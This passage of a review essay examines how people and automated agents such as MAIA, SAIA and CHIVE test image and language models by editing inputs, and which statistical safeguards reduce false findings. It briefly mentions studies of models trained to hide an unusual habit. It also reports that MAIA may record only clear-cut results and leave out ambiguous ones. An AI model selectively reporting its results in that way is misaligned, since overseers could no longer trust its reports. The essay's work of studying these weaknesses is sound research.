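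"Interactive" also covers different activities. By changing an applicant's test score, a user can check a specific belief about that feature. By selecting patches of a bird image, a user can check a belief about location, such as one suggested by a heat map, but not a belief about colour or shape. Viewing a row of counterfactuals involves no choice, and a conversation can answer questions that no edit could. We would not learn much about whether "interactivity works" by averaging such studies.

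In *Editable XAI* (2026), participants edited the rules in an explanation of how an AI made its decisions, rather than the AI's inputs. A version called CoExplain combined their changes with improvements from the AI. The paper reports that editing greatly improved understanding. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." But understanding a rule you wrote is different from discovering how an existing network behaves. Editing an input can show a user that her expectations about the network are wrong, whereas rewriting the rule lets her make it fit those expectations. CoExplain may be less prone to this problem, since the paper suggests that the AI's contributions helped people see beyond their own assumptions.

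An interactive page also looks better when compared with a bare list of attributes than with a good static explanation. In the admissions experiment, the black-box interactive page beat the control by 2.3 answers but the white-box static page by only 1.0. Sixt and colleagues found it hard to beat even a simple grid of pictures and scores, which is very easy to make.

### Did editing correct or reinforce prior beliefs?

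Better understanding would be an indirect sign that people had overcome some mistaken beliefs. The admissions quiz included unnamed attributes to measure this, but the published results combine all 12 questions, so we don't know whether interactivity helped most where participants had no expectations or where their expectations already pointed to the right answer.

Liu, Lai and Tan warn that interactive explanations may instead reinforce human biases, though they call the finding preliminary. After the two tasks about defendants, they asked people which three features had most influenced their predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had used interactive explanations were more likely than the static groups to choose age and type of offence, and less likely to choose prior convictions. In the reoffending task, the interactive group more often chose race and sex, and less often the seriousness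 of the charge.

This result is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than it first seems. The researchers measured each feature's importance by its correlation with what defendants actually did. By that measure, prior convictions were among the top three features in the pretrial task and age was not, so people did shift towards less informative features. In the reoffending task, however, race was in the top three, as the researchers acknowledge, and the seriousness of the charge was not. Some participants may have noticed a real pattern in the data. Race would still be an unacceptable basis for a decision about a defendant, but relying on it would be a different problem from holding on to a false belief.

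Nobody asked participants beforehand which features they expected to matter, so we can't tell whether interactivity created their beliefs or reinforced existing ones. The interactive version also listed the features with their weights, which may have drawn attention to some features whether or not people made any edits.

The most direct discussion of confirmation bias is in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), which studies software agents that learn by trial and error. It compares HIGHLIGHTS, which shows people videos chosen for them of an agent's behaviour, with ASQ-IT, which lets them ask for the behaviour they want to see. All the HIGHLIGHTS users felt they lacked control over the videos, and four said they struggled to confirm or refute their hypotheses. One said that even 100 videos "wouldn't help me because I need to refute". The researchers attribute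 an unwarranted rise in some participants' confidence to confirmation bias.

People who could ask for videos also thought of a wider range of hypotheses. Three of the eight ASQ-IT users suggested explanations involving things the study had never introduced, such as the agent's speed or lane changes, while HIGHLIGHTS users kept to ideas based on the examples they had already seen. With so few people this is only a hint, but it matters because people can only test hypotheses they have thought of. Users in this study chose what to watch, which is closer to searching a classifier's existing predictions than to editing a picture.

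Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that a user might instead keep editing until the explanation seems to agree with her, but they did not test this. A test would need to record what each participant believed at the start, give her a model that contradicts that belief, and keep every edit she made, including those she abandoned. None of the comparisons described here did all three. A yoked group that saw the same edits without choosing them would also help separate the effect of choosing the edits from the effect of seeing the pictures.

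Two4Two could supply the model for such an experiment, since its software can change one feature without changing anything else in the picture. But its designers invented the animals Peeky and Stretchy so that participants would have no prior beliefs about them. To study confirmation bias with these animals, researchers would first have to give participants a belief about them.

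## Which parts of the testing need a human?

A person who tests a model by editing its inputs does five jobs:

1. She proposes a hypothesis about what the model responds to.
2. She makes an edit that tests it.
3. She judges whether the edit is clean, meaning that it changes only the feature under test.
4. She reads the result.
5. She decides whether the dependence she has found matters.

Software can now do the first four jobs, and it makes edits and counts results faster and more consistently than a person can. It is less reliable at choosing what to investigate and deciding when to stop. The fifth job depends on what the model is for, and editing inputs can't show that.

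### Proposing a hypothesis

People's first ideas about a model are often wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning to work out where a network failed to detect objects such as giraffes, trains and broccoli. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs. Two programs, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, made some of the groups by collecting similar pictures with many errors, and the other groups were random samples of the network's mistakes. For each group, the student described the kind of picture they thought the network failed on, such as "broccoli on pizza".

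The researchers then looked for more photographs that fitted each description and measured the gap

G = A(all) − A(described)

where A(all) is the network's accuracy on pictures of that object in general and A(described) is its accuracy on pictures that fit the description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if G was above 0.2. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for DOMINO's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random mistakes, though only the difference between DOMINO and the random groups was statistically significant.

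Descriptions that fitted nearly all the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the groups the two programs made. As an invented example, suppose the network misses one giraffe in ten, whether or not the giraffe is behind a tree. A program that looks for groups of similar errors could still collect 20 missed giraffes behind trees. The student would see a perfect pattern, but not the many giraffes behind trees that the network had detected.

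People also found different patterns in the same pictures. Three students described each group of pictures. For the groups made by the two programs, all three gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time, and all three gave different ones 30% of the time. This variety can be useful if somebody tests all the ideas, but a user working alone has only her own ideas to test.

The students had no way to test their hypotheses. One of them wanted to see other pictures to find out "how good my label (hypothesis) was". The 51% therefore describes people's first ideas, before any testing. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *What Did My AI Learn?*, studied data scientists who could test their hypotheses. They regard this work as sensemaking, in which people gradually build a mental picture of how a model behaves, and designed a tool called AIFinnity to support it. Ten data scientists used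 the tool to choose an image-captioning model, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers report that AIFinnity matched the way participants thought and helped them discover and validate a variety of behaviours. Such a study can show how people work, but we would need a check like the one by Johnson and colleagues to know how often their conclusions are right.

The tool people use can affect which ideas they have. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, 60 people each used one of three interfaces to look for gender bias in a captioning model. Those who could mask parts of an image tested particular visual cues and the context around them. Those who could filter the captions found broader differences in the language used for men and women. Someone with only the masking tool might never think to compare the wording of many captions.

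#### Hypotheses from language models

Language models can produce many plausible hypotheses. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took four published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to find the cause of a language model's odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some prompts in its training data had been translated into English but their answers had not. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

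The researchers conclude that hypotheses are rarely scarce, and that telling good ones from bad ones is the more important skill. But they had only four cases, and they knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Language models also have blind spots. SAIA, the agent that tests image models, had one for planted biases that went against common associations.

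People have such blind spots too, but a person may know things about a model that its outputs do not show. The What-If Tool user who found a disconnected feature knew the model was supposed to use it. Without that knowledge, the flat plot would have looked like normal model behavior.

Someone also has to notice a behaviour before anyone can guess its cause. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a system in which language models find and investigate unexpected behaviour in another language model. A screening model reads 30 answers to each prompt and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. When it had only written criteria, it picked uninteresting behaviours with too little variety. The researchers had to review its choices by hand repeatedly, and they assembled 185 examples of good and bad ratings to guide it. CHIVE can now search for unexpected behaviour by itself, but the researchers report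 that the screening stage took more manual work than any other part of the system.

### Making the edit

An agent, in this context, is a language model that can use software tools and decide what to do next from the results. The Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, or MAIA, was an early one for vision models. Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built it from GPT-4V, a model that accepts both text and images. A user asks a question, such as what a particular component of a network responds to, and MAIA writes short programs to investigate:

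1. It often begins by finding the 15 photographs in a standard collection that activate the component most strongly.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what they have in common.
3. It generates new pictures from written descriptions, or edits existing ones by written instruction.
4. It measures the component's response and revises the hypothesis.

In one investigation, MAIA generated an image of a pet wearing a bow tie and another of a child wearing one, to see whether a component responded to the bow tie in both. In another investigation, it gave a horse an antelope's horns. Ordinary photo collections contain nothing like the horse with horns, so nobody could have run that test by searching for examples.

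Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with human experts who had the same tools and instructions, and with MILAN, an earlier system that describes a fixed set of pictures without running any tests. They took 100 components from each of three networks and had the experts describe a random quarter of them. A language model turned each description into seven prompts for pictures that should activate the component and seven for unrelated pictures. The researchers pooled the prompts. For each description, another language model then chose the seven prompts whose pictures were most likely to activate the component, judging by that description. If the description was good, the component should respond strongly to those pictures.

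MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's for all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'. This suggests that the agent can take over routine testing from specialists. But the pool contained only pictures that one of the descriptions had suggested. If a component responds to trains or dogs and one description mentions dogs, a description that mentions only trains will score lower. If MAIA, MILAN and the expert all miss the dogs, the pool will probably contain no dogs, and all three descriptions will look accurate.

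Artificial components with known answers avoid part of this problem. The researchers made some from software that returns the probability that a specified concept is in a picture. On these, MAIA again beat MILAN and was comparable to the human experts. These components are cleaner than those in real networks, since each responds to what its designers specified. SAIA's test on 130 models with planted biases was closer to a real investigation, because the agent had to find an unwanted dependence in a model that also did its normal job.

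CHIVE edits text. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a program that included a function for generating random numbers. The function takes two values called max and min, multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds the result down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly described the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. CHIVE's investigating agent renamed max and min to a and b and left everything else alone. The mistake then appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the effect of the edit was

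1/30 − 26/30 ≈ −0.83

The agent also tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" produced the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The agent concluded that Gemma had relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

A programmer might well have thought of renaming the values, but she would be much less likely to repeat each test 30 times. Repetition matters because the answers vary enough that one pair of queries could mislead her. In its more thorough mode, CHIVE runs roughly 10 to 15 edits per investigation, so it collects 300 to 450 answers. This costs about two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

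Agents are still too expensive to run on every component. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for describing thousands of components but affordable for a handful, so something else has to choose which ones. Agents can also fail to finish. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with a newer language model, about ten components of one network and 20 of another got no description on the first attempt.

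### Judging whether the edit is clean

A person can reject a faulty edit, as Kirchler and colleagues argued, but may look for faults mainly when the result is disappointing. CHIVE instead uses a language model that is not shown the result to check the edits. This model compares the original prompt with the edited one, describes the difference and flags any edit that changed several things at once. It flagged up to one edit in ten, even though the edits were made by an agent whose task was to isolate causes and came from investigations that another model had already approved. Some of the faults were accidental, because an agent that rewrites a long prompt can easily change more than intended.

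The researchers also had an agent redo each edit from its written description. About 10% of the results did not recur, which suggests they depended on some detail of the wording rather than the feature the description named. A user editing photographs could run the same check by redoing her edit from scratch, but few people would have the patience.

Edits to text are easier to check than edits to pictures. Software can list every word that differs between two prompts, but almost any edit to a photograph changes thousands of pixels, and someone has to decide which changes are important. A person's knowledge can be hard to replace here. For example, if an edit accidentally enlarged the heart in a medical image, a radiologist would know that the classifier could be responding to that change, though she might miss subtler ones.

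### Reading the result

Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needs "human steering" to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples. They had tried to limit the bias by letting MAIA query a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has no record of the earlier experiments and so no hypothesis to confirm. MAIA can send it images and prompt it to describe what the highlighted regions contain or have in common.

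The weakness is that MAIA decides when to get a second opinion. The researchers saw it do so when its earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. If expected results don't get a second opinion, MAIA is making the same mistake as a user who inspects only the edits she dislikes. It also chooses which results to record, such as those that clearly support or refute a hypothesis, so it could leave out ambiguous ones.

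CHIVE leaves less room for this kind of bias. The screening model writes a yes-or-no question about the behaviour before any editing begins, and nobody changes it afterwards. A separate model answers the question for every response, and the result is the change in the share of yes answers. To build their test set, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it moved that share by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moved it by 15 or less, and they left out the edits in between.

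The agent still has to turn these numbers into an explanation, and the researchers trust its explanations much less than the measurements. They describe the explanations as often compelling but think many are partly wrong or omit important causes, so they use only the measured changes as ground truth. Someone who edits photographs to test a classifier should probably treat her own conclusions the same way. In an invented example, if the score fell by 0.4 when she removed a hat, reporting that drop would be much safer than claiming that the classifier recognises cowboys by their hats.

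It isn't clear that people interpret results better than agents do. Most participants in Dunbar's gene experiment kept a belief that their own results contradicted. People may also stop looking after they find the first of two causes, as SAIA often did.

### Predicting the result without running the test

People who trust an explanation may feel they no longer need to test it. Two studies from 2026 examined how well explanations let people, or other models, predict the effect of an edit. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability.

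In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer. The volunteers then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question, for instance one with "some" in place of "all". They did this first without an explanation and then with GPT-4's own explanation of its original answer. The study used 50 questions with seven alterations each.

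When the volunteers saw explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each round, chance could easily produce a gain in accuracy of that size. No group saw the questions twice without explanations, so part of the gain might also have come from a second look.

The volunteers' comments suggest why the benefit was so uneven. Explanations helped when they included a rule that also answered the altered question. Without such a rule, a persuasive detail could mislead volunteers. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

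Language models doing the same task gained much more from the explanations, about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two models and 30 for the weaker. They could also respond that the information was insufficient, so part of the gain may have come from answering more often. On the questions that people had answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. Researchers who substitute language models for users could therefore overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

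Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations that come from inside the network. They gave a language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change a certain behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In some conditions, the predicting model could also consult one of three tools that read the network's activity:

- An activation oracle answers questions about that activity in ordinary language.
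- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activity at each word.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity down into features with short labels.

The table gives the results for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. The measure is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

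| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature under test and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the cause only three times. Heat maps have a similar limitation.

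The predictor sometimes filled gaps in the evidence with a plausible but wrong explanation. In one example, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions kept referring to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen him for his fame and that changing the default would make no difference. But changing it stopped Gemma from using the name.

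These tools have helped in other studies of models trained to hide an unusual habit, where the tools revealed content that did not belong in the conversation. In CHIVE's cases, the causes were ordinary parts of the prompt, which the predictor could already see. The comparison also excluded tools that intervene in the network, because intervening would come close to running the test itself.

Asking the model under study how an edit would change its behaviour does not remove the need to test either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to make such predictions about themselves, using tens of thousands of CHIVE's results. The models improved a great deal and came close to Opus 4.8. However, when the researchers trained two small models on the same data about one of them, the second model predicted the first's behaviour as well as the first did. The models seem to have learned from the test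 results rather than from any special access to their own workings.

### Deciding whether the dependence matters

A test can establish that a model depends on a feature, but people have to decide whether that is a fault, based on what might happen when the model is wrong. SAIA reported that CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers. This may be harmless in software that searches holiday photographs, and even helpful, since teachers tend to be in classrooms. YOLOv8 similarly responds more strongly to pedestrians near a crosswalk, which could be dangerous in a car because people also cross the road elsewhere.

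People also decide how large an effect has to be to count. Johnson and colleagues counted a weakness as real only if accuracy dropped by at least 20 percentage points. DOMINO still did better than PlaneSpot and the random groups at the other thresholds they tried. But the appropriate threshold depends on the use. A drop of five points might be acceptable for sorting photographs of broccoli and unacceptable for detecting pedestrians. A program can apply any threshold, but a person has to take responsibility for choosing it.

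A mistaken hypothesis becomes expensive at this stage. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company that believes its self-driving system fails to recognise stop signs in snow. It might pay for more photographs of snowy roads or delay the launch in cold regions. If the system actually recognises the signs just as well in snow, the company has wasted its money, and retraining might make the system worse elsewhere.

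Even the choice of features involves human judgement. CHIVE excluded behaviours whose causes were too vague to state clearly, such as a combination of story elements that makes a model prefer a certain name for a character, in order to keep test cases that a reader could reasonably predict. That preference is just as real, but people have no convenient word for its cause. A search limited to features that people can name will miss dependences like this, whether a person or a program carries it out.

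The people a model describes may notice faults that its developers overlook. Mohammadzadeh (2026), in *Designing for Friction*, gives a first-person account of masking parts of images and seeing how a captioning model's descriptions changed. She argues that clashes between the model's description and the user's own view can be productive, because they connect the model's behaviour with lived experience. One person's account can explain why a caption that seems accurate to a developer might offend or misrepresent someone, though it cannot show how often the model makes mistakes.

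None of this makes people's judgements dependable. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, some participants accepted a model they knew was biased. They may have had good reasons, since a biased model can still be useful, or they may have thought the bias was someone else's responsibility. A program could have measured the bias more accurately than they could, but it could not have decided whether the bias was acceptable.

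### How much to hand over

MAIA's developers would like to automate most of this work. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Rott Shaham gives the goal as "an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously". There is a good case for this, since human experts were not clearly better than MAIA at describing components, and only about half of the students' hypotheses about a network's weaknesses were correct. An agent can also repeat a test 30 times, which would bore a person, and apply the same rule to welcome and unwelcome results if its designers require it.

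The warning that agents need human steering is also becoming outdated, because it concerned a system built on GPT-4V and language models have improved greatly since then. CHIVE's agents investigate thousands of behaviours without a person directing each investigation. The comparison between MAIA and human experts doesn't show what steering would add, because it didn't include people working with MAIA.

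More capable models will not necessarily fix a shared blind spot, though. In CHIVE's evaluation runs, the same Claude model chose the behaviours, designed the edits and judged the investigations. The model's judgement affects which edits are tried, but not the measured effect of each one. If it never proposes a certain cause, that cause goes untested, and the model may also miss the omission when it reviews the work. A person who is worse at testing can still help, because she is likely to overlook different things.

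This favours having people choose the question and define what counts as a fault, while agents run most of the tests. People should also suggest hypotheses, particularly when they know how the model is supposed to work or have experienced its mistakes.

Another drawback of handing over the whole loop is that a user who receives only the agent's final report is again reading a static explanation, with a well-written story in place of a heat map. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading such stories, but hardly more accurate. It is better if the user can also see each edit and its result, and ask for edits the agent did not try. For the random-number function, she might ask what happens when the names are "max" and "min" but a comment in the code states the correct range.

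## Which safeguards make interactive testing more reliable?

Users who can see every edit and ask for new ones can still fool themselves, but several safeguards may make this less likely. Researchers have tried some on working models, including control edits, corrections for running many tests, and checks on fresh images. The best evidence for writing down a prediction comes from people reading charts, and the evidence for considering a rival hypothesis comes from psychology and medicine, so these two habits may not help as much when someone is editing photographs.

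### Writing down a prediction

Before running the classifier, a user might write down that adding make-up will raise the smile score by at least 0.1 on eight of ten faces, and that she will discard any edit that also changes the mouth. If the score rises on only four faces, she can't easily claim that she expected a weak effect. The discard rule also stops her from looking for faults only in the results she dislikes.

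Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, tested a similar habit with scatterplots. They asked 80 people 16 questions, such as how programmers' income relates to their free time. Half first drew the trend they expected. Everyone then saw a sample of data, which was sometimes misleading, and described the relationship they thought was really there.

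People who had drawn a prediction were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. Of the relationships they claimed to see, 47.2% did not exist, compared with 53.5% for the others. Drawing the prediction added almost no time.

However, the researchers had set the true relationships to match what another group of people believed on average, so participants who relied on common sense would often have been right. Someone looking for a hidden fault in a classifier cannot count on common sense being right. Participants also seemed to cling to their predictions. Those who had made one were less willing to trust large samples, and one participant dismissed a large sample that disagreed with their belief as "wrong in some sense".

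In a second experiment, with 120 people, Koonchanok and colleagues tried to counter this by marking in red the points that contradicted a participant's prediction. The marking did not significantly improve accuracy. Writing down a prediction makes an unexpected result easier to notice, but the user can still explain it away.

### Naming a rival hypothesis

A rival hypothesis helps the user choose a test, because she can look for a picture on which the two hypotheses predict different scores. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018), which is about rule-based models, describes an experiment on myside bias, a close relative of confirmation bias. Of the people told to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis, 27.5% showed the bias, compared with 50% of the control group.

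But considering more possibilities is not always better. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthesiologists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who stayed open to every option did not do much better. Those who quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. In the artificial universe that Garavan and colleagues studied, students who had learned to generate several hypotheses and try to disprove each one did worse than the others.

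These results are compatible if people need a specific idea to work with and can consider only a few alternatives at once. Someone testing a classifier may therefore benefit more from one plausible alternative than from a long list, though neither experiment compared the two.

### The problem of many tests

An editing tool makes it easy to try one feature after another until something seems to work. Suppose a user tests 20 features that have no effect on average, using a separate random sample of faces for each. If each test is at the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. The chance of at least one false finding is

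1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%.

An ordinary classifier gives the same score every time it receives the same picture, but a test can still mislead by chance because its result depends on which images the user picks. Suppose that changing the hair colour raises the score on half of all faces and lowers it by the same amount on the other half. If the user picks five faces at random, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five scores will move in the same direction. Running the classifier again on those five faces would only repeat the misleading result.

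Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, found that more than 60% of the insights people reported while exploring data with charts were false. Sarma et al. (2024), in *Odds and insights*, explain that the data were synthetic and that participants were supposed to report "any reliable observations". They also suggest that the extent of the problem depends on people's incentives and on how the charts show uncertainty, so the 60% figure may not apply to users who edit pictures.

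Zgraggen and colleagues found that a statistical correction could work about as well as checking the findings on separate data, provided it counted every comparison a person had made, including those that led to no insight. Koonchanok and colleagues point out that counting these comparisons required someone to review the participants' actions and eye movements by hand. An editing tool could automate part of the counting by recording every query. A reader could then see whether a user who reports one striking edit had tried two features or 200.

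### Limiting false discoveries

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would need to pass at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but it can miss many real effects. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

The procedure uses each feature's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the feature had no effect. The user sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with the limit (k/m) × q, where q is the false discovery rate she will accept. She keeps the feature with the last p-value that is within its limit, and all the features before it. The table gives an invented example with five features and q = 0.05.

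| Feature | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Make-up | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Skin tone | 0.029 | 0.03 |
| Hair | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| Background | 0.600 | 0.05 |

Skin tone is the last feature within its limit, so the user reports the mouth, make-up and skin tone. She includes make-up, even though it exceeds its own limit, because a later feature is within its limit. Without any correction she would also have reported hair, and with the stricter correction she would have reported only the mouth.

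Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, applied this idea to individual predictions. Their main test works as follows:

1. The user chooses regions of a picture that do not overlap.
2. For each region, software generates many plausible replacements at random, and the model scores each edited picture.
3. The software counts how many of the K replacements score at least as high as the original, adds 1, and divides by K + 1 to get a p-value.
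4. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure decides which regions to report.

If none of 99 replacements scores as high as the original, for example, the p-value is 1/100. The randomness comes from the replacements, since there is only one picture. Burns and colleagues test whether the original output is surprisingly high compared with the outputs for uninformative replacements. They do not test whether changing a region has any effect at all, because almost any change to a network's input will alter its output slightly.

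Generating that many replacements is slow for photographs, so they also developed a test that needs only one per region. If z is the fall in the model's output when a region is replaced, the test looks for a cutoff c such that

(1 + number of regions with z ≤ −c) / (number of regions with z ≥ c) ≤ q

A region that doesn't matter is as likely to produce a large rise as a large fall, so counting the large rises gives an estimate of how many large falls are due to chance. If 20 regions have large falls and three have large rises, the estimated share of false findings is (1 + 3)/20, or 20%.

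Burns and colleagues used this faster test to study Inception v3, an image classifier, on 50 photographs. They selected 222 regions by hand, and the test identified 72 as important at a false discovery rate of 20%. Even if the procedure worked as intended, about 14 of those 72 could be false positives on average. The mathematical guarantee is weaker when several regions come from the same photograph, although in simulations the share of false positives exceeded 20% in only one case, where it was 21.2%.

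The findings depended somewhat on the regions' exact positions. When the researchers shifted the software-selected boxes diagonally by one pixel and repeated the test, the sets of important boxes had an average overlap of 0.75, where 1 means identical sets. A user could make the same check by slightly redrawing the outline of her edit and rerunning the classifier.

### Control edits and combinations

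The user should also make edits that her hypothesis predicts will have no effect. These edits can reveal that the hypothesis is too narrow, and can also show how much the editing itself disturbs the classifier.

In an example from Burns and colleagues, Inception v3 gave a photograph of an airship a score of 0.970 for the correct class. The score fell to 0.052 when software replaced the airship. Replacing an ordinary patch of sky, which serves as a control, also lowered the score, to 0.811, and the test flagged the sky as important. When the researchers inspected the edited picture, they found that the software had filled the sky unrealistically. Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix this, because the correction assumes that the edits are sound. The control suggests that a fall of 0.16 on this picture could easily come from a bad fill, whereas a fall of 0.92 is much harder to dismiss.

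Changing one feature at a time makes confounded edits less likely, but it can miss features that stand in for each other, so the user should try combinations after the single edits. With ten features, testing each one and all 45 pairs would take 55 tests. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at a 5% significance threshold would be about 94%. It is therefore better to choose a few pairs in advance, such as a ballplayer's glove and uniform, than to test them all.

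Important features can also be hard to detect when they are correlated. Burns and colleagues built an artificial model in which each feature counted only if its partner was also above a threshold. When the features were independent, the faster test found 83.6% of the important ones, but when they were correlated, it found only 2.5%. The slower test found none. This probably happened because the software predicted each replacement from the remaining features, so the replacement was often above the threshold too. An inpainting program could cause the same problem by removing a player's glove and painting in another one. The user would have to check that the feature was gone before concluding that it made no difference.

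### Checking on fresh images

A user who has explored many edits can choose her best finding and test it on pictures she has not used before. If she tests only that one hypothesis at the 5% level, the chance of a false finding is 5%, however many ideas she tried earlier. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, recall the statistician John Tukey's warning that it is "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

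Fresh images also give a better estimate of an effect's size. If a user tests 20 features on a few faces and picks the one with the largest average change, that feature is probably influential, but its measured effect was probably also inflated by chance. Burns and colleagues call this the winner's curse. The effect will usually be smaller on new faces, even when it is real.

Researchers have used such checks with image models. Johnson and colleagues checked students' hypotheses against more photographs, and only about half of those they checked held up. The automated agent SAIA dropped its first theory about teddy bears after a similar check.

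The check works only if the user chooses the new pictures without seeing how the classifier scores their edited versions. Another edit of the same face does not count as a new picture. She should also set the sample size beforehand, since she could otherwise keep adding faces until the result looks right. Even a new sample will not expose a confounded edit if the tool makes the same unwanted change every time.

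### Offering evidence on both sides

Software could also help people look for evidence against their ideas. Miller argues that most decision-support systems recommend a decision and defend it. He thinks they should move toward asking users what they have in mind and giving them the evidence for and against it, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

In his example, a doctor is trying to identify a skin lesion. The system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. She can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

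Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions. He acknowledges that it will probably require more mental effort than following a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore this evidence too.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who estimated whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers measured the evidence that a feature x, such as the age of the house, provides for a hypothesis h as

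log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a positive value supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices, also without the prediction. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

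| What participants saw | Error (Brier score) | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for the prediction only | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated probabilities and the truth, so a lower score is better. The third group did best, by a small but statistically significant margin. Hiding the prediction seems to explain why people followed fewer wrong predictions, since the second group improved almost as much on that measure. Seeing evidence for every price helped people avoid rejecting good predictions. But the evidence could still mislead them. In a follow-up with 95 other people, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone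 who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, although the correct answer was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Those in the evaluative group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their average Brier score was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without help and 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's estimate, but the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. Only 62.6% of the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round.

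Differences in the AI's accuracy may explain some of the disagreement. Le and colleagues chose houses so that the AI was wrong half the time, which gave people a reason to ignore its recommendations. In the income task, the AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases from which the researcher drew the examples, so hiding its estimate removed useful information.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people require before they say yes. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. If H is the rate at which someone correctly reports a theme, F is the rate at which she reports one that isn't there, and Z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, her threshold is

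c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

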